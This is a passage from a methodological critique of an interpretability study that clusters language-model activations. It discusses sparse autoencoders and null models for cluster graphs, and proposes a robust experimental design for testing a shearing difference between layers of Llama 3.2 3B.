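The edges did affect one cluster, the only one in which "alphabetic" was the most common label. It disappeared without the edges and didn't appear when the researchers clustered the autoencoder's feature directions. They treat this contrast as their main finding, and it is a better claim than the one about overall purity. But of the cluster's 161 features, 83 are alphabetic and about 71 symbolic. If seven alphabetic features had swapped places with symbolic ones from other clusters, the reported "alphabetic purity" would have dropped from about 0.5 to 0. The proportion of alphabetic features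 in the cluster is a steadier measure. They make up 52% of it, at least twice their share of all features. The paper gives neither the purity nor this proportion for the 12 settings.

Two of the paper's other checks could hardly have failed. One used five different ranges for how often a feature must be active, but considered only features already among the 2,048. Three of the ranges gave the same features, and the other two dropped 25 and 35. The other check ran the model on Python code, but used the new activations only to decide which features to keep. The similarity scores for the 2,030 remaining features still came from the original text, so the ARI of 0.94 between old and new clusters is weak evidence that the clusters would hold on new text.

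### New text for every clustering

A new seed changes the starting centroids of k-means, whereas new text changes the activations and therefore the final centroids, the local directions and the edges. The researcher should draw a new sample of text for every repeat and assign whole documents to samples rather than single tokens. Tokens from the same article have related activations, so splitting an article between samples would make the results look more repeatable than they are.

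To match the atlas's average of about 1,560 activations per cluster at C = 128, the researcher needs 100,000 activations for 64 clusters and 400,000 for 256. An edge filter with a minimum of 256 activations then allows at most about six usable edges per cluster at every C, rather than fewer as C grows. If more text isn't available, the researcher can use 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 activations for 64, 128 and 256 clusters. Every estimate is then noisier, but the comparison between values of C is still fair.

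### What each null model removes

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some principal components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, significant at the usual 5% level, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this with some success.

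Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations. The harder cases are results that are well above chance but no better than those from a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found such a case with sparse autoencoders. They trained them on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which passages had the right tokens highlighted. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

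A random network can score well because the same token starts with the same vector every time, so a feature can respond to one word even if the model has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the scores fell to near chance. Random networks would probably also produce clusters that each hold a single word, so such clusters are weak evidence of learning. The number of different tokens a feature responds to is a better measure, since it rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones.

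The table shows what four null models keep and remove when a researcher applies them to a cluster graph.

| Null model | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with matched covariance | Mean and overall spread in every direction | Separate groups, curvature and extreme values |
| Random bases | Activations, clusters and edges | The fit between each cluster's directions and its data |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Number of nodes, and of edges at each node | Which clusters have an edge between them |
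| Randomly initialised model | Text, tokens and architecture | Everything the model learned |

To make the Gaussian data, the researcher computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the real activations, finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, and generates points

x = μ + Lz

where z is a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve. K-means divides this single cloud into C clusters, and the graph will have edges, loops and some disagreement between neighbouring clusters. A statistic has to differ from these values before it can count as evidence of anything beyond the overall spread. Real activations may have more extreme values than a Gaussian. Shuffling each principal component's values among the tokens would keep those values while breaking the links between components.

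Random bases are easy to beat if they are equally likely to point in any direction, as in the atlas's test. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also tried random directions drawn from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance. These point mostly along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Using them in the atlas's test, after making them perpendicular within each cluster, would make it much stricter.

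For degree-preserving rewiring, the researcher picks two edges at random, a–b and c–d, and replaces them with a–d and c–b unless that would create a duplicate or link a node to itself. After many such swaps, every node has as many edges as before, but they lead to different nodes. Rewiring can't test the number of independent cycles, which changes only if the number of separate pieces does. It is also a weak test of the clustering coefficient, which is normally high in any graph that links nearby centroids. A graph built from the Gaussian data is a better comparison.

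*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partly trained models, models with only some layers reset, and random rotations of the activations. Partly trained models would show when a pattern appears during training. Rotations leave all the distances and angles in a cluster graph unchanged, so they are no use as a null model here, but they are a good check for errors in the code.

Besides using null models to check whether a method finds structure that isn't there, researchers can use data with known structure to check whether it misses any. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A cluster-graph study could run a similar test on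 artificial data whose loops should close, using the same sample sizes as for the real activations.

### Comparing the effect with the spread

When a finding compares two values, its robustness depends on how much the difference between them varies across settings, rather than how much each value varies. Suppose shearing at layer 4 is 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22 with 64, 128 and 256 clusters, and shearing at layer 12 is 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12. Each layer's score varies by 0.08, nearly as much as the gap between the layers, but the gap is 0.10 every time. The claim that shearing is higher at layer 4 therefore holds at all three cluster counts.

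A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the term in psychology in 2016. Reporting every result prevents researchers from trying many settings and publishing only the one that worked best. It also shows which choice matters. If a contrast fails at 3 of 18 settings and all three have the same C, the result probably depends on C, whereas scattered failures would not point to any single choice.

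Agreement across the grid can mislead if some settings barely change the analysis. For example, testing three values of a penalty that is too small to matter triples the number of results without adding information. Researchers can guard against this by reporting, along with the final score, how much each setting changed the clusters or edges. They also shouldn't treat the settings as independent experiments, because many of them use the same activations and often the same centroids.

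What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, and a grid can omit the choice that matters most. The researcher should therefore fix the grid and the claim before seeing the results. The atlas covers six layers of Llama, which gives 15 pairs, and several statistics for each. With that many comparisons, some large differences are likely to occur by chance.

### Tests outside the graph

If clusters reflect distinctions that the model uses, crossing a boundary between them should affect its output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, developed a method that could test this, although they didn't use clusters. They took the activations of two prompts after a model's first layer and replaced the first with 50 mixtures of the two, one at a time, along the straight line from the first to the second. At each step, they measured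 how far the output of the model's final layer had moved from its original value.

For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the final layer hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For three pairs of similar prompts, it changed steadily. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and in models with more training, and almost absent in models with random weights. Janiak and colleagues report similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

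A researcher could apply this to a cluster graph by comparing pairs of activations from neighbouring clusters with equally distant pairs from the same cluster. If k-means has divided a smooth region at an arbitrary place, the model's output should jump no more often between clusters than within them.

Steering is another way to test a finding. Shafran and colleagues found that moving activations towards the centres of their regions usually steered the output better than using features from sparse autoencoders. This is useful evidence because k-means and the mixture model are fitted without information from the model's later layers.

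But an intervention needs a null model too. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones on whether editing a feature changed the intended fact and left others alone. The fully trained ones scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.73. Some of these baselines were less random than they sound. For example, one let each direction move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, which is far enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. Even so, a successful edit doesn't by itself show that the method has found the right directions.

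### A design for one claim

The atlas's most promising contrast is that shearing is lower at layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B than at layer 4. Javidnia found a median of 0.162 at layer 12, from 178 edges, and 0.262 at layer 4, from 80 edges. The scores of individual edges at layer 16 have a standard deviation of about 0.07. If layers 4 and 12 are similar and the edges are roughly independent, the gap of 0.100 has a standard error of about 0.012. Random variation between edges is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the settings or the amount of data still could. The gap may also shrink a little on new text, because these two layers had the lowest and highest medians of the six.

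The design uses all the values that Javidnia tried at layer 16: 64, 128 and 256 clusters, 16 and 32 directions per cluster, and 4, 6 and 8 neighbours. Running all 18 combinations with five clustering seeds, each paired with its own sample of text, gives 90 builds per layer. These builds require only 15 separate clusterings, because the researcher can reuse each one for all six combinations of directions and neighbours.

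Each of the five samples has 400,000 activations per layer. The researcher uses all of them for 256 clusters, half for 128 and a quarter for 64. The activations from both layers should come from the same tokens, so that differences in the text can't create a gap between the layers. If the layers didn't differ and each were equally likely to score lower in any sample, layer 12 would score lower in all five samples one time in 32. Five is the smallest number of samples that brings this chance below 5%.

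Keeping the same number of activations per cluster doesn't ensure equal noise at layers 4 and 12. Estimates of shearing tend to be too high when an edge has few activations, and layer 4 kept fewer than half as many edges as layer 12. Layer 4's edges also seem harder to measure. The median ratio of actual mismatch to guaranteed minimum was 15.5 at layer 4 and 6.4 at layer 12, which suggests that the activations on layer 4's edges vary less along their weakest direction.

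The researcher can correct for this by computing the score s of every edge twice, from 128 activations and from 256. If the noise in s² is proportional to 1/n, as it was for one of Javidnia's edges, then

corrected s² = 2 · s²(256) − s²(128)

For that edge, the published scores at 256 and 512 activations are 0.074 and 0.057. The same formula with these sizes gives a corrected score of about 0.03, somewhat below the 0.040 measured with 2,736 activations. Noise at 256 activations adds about 0.004 to s² here. The gap between the layers is 0.042 in s², so noise would have to be about ten times as large at layer 4 to explain the whole gap.

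Three null models apply: Gaussian data with each layer's covariance, random bases with the same covariance, and a Llama with random weights. Rewiring does not apply, because most rewired pairs of clusters would share no border and so have no activations from which to compute shearing. Before running anything, the researcher should also decide how large a gap would count. A threshold of 0.05, half the published gap, would be sensible but arbitrary.

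| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Layer 12 is lower by at least 0.05 at all 18 settings and lower in all five samples, after correction for noise, and the null models give a much smaller gap | Strong support for the claim |
| The gap reverses at one value of C | The claim holds only at some scales |
| The gap disappears after correction for noise | The published gap came from too little data |
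| Gaussian data give the same gap | The layers differ in overall spread, and the clusters add nothing |
| Random bases give the same gap | The fit between each cluster's directions and its data doesn't explain the gap |
| The random-weight model gives the same gap | The text or the architecture explains the gap, not learning |
| Layer 4 keeps too few edges at some settings | No conclusion at those settings |

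The three neighbour counts take almost no effort to include, but agreement among them is weak evidence that a finding is robust, because going from 4 to 8 neighbours added only 21 edges to the graph in the shearing analysis at layer 16.

A test outside the graph could show whether shearing is related to the model's output. For two neighbouring clusters u and v, the researcher adds one of u's directions to activations in u and records how the next-token probabilities change. The researcher then uses the two clusters' principal components to find the matching direction in v, adds it to activations in v, and compares the changes. If shearing is related to the output, the changes should be more similar on edges with low shearing than on edges with high shearing, and more similar than those produced by randomly chosen directions. It's best to compare edges within one layer, because layers may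 differ in how strongly they affect the output.

The design needs little compute. Five samples of 400,000 activations, keeping every eighth token, require 16 million tokens of text. At two bytes per number, the two layers take up about 25 GB, and the random-weight model needs as much again. The real data and three null models require 720 builds but only 90 clusterings, because the random bases reuse the clusterings of the real data. The computation should take roughly a few hours on one data-centre GPU, since the design leaves out the jamming analysis and the gradients it requires. The intervention test would take longer, because it has to run the model again for every direction and edge.
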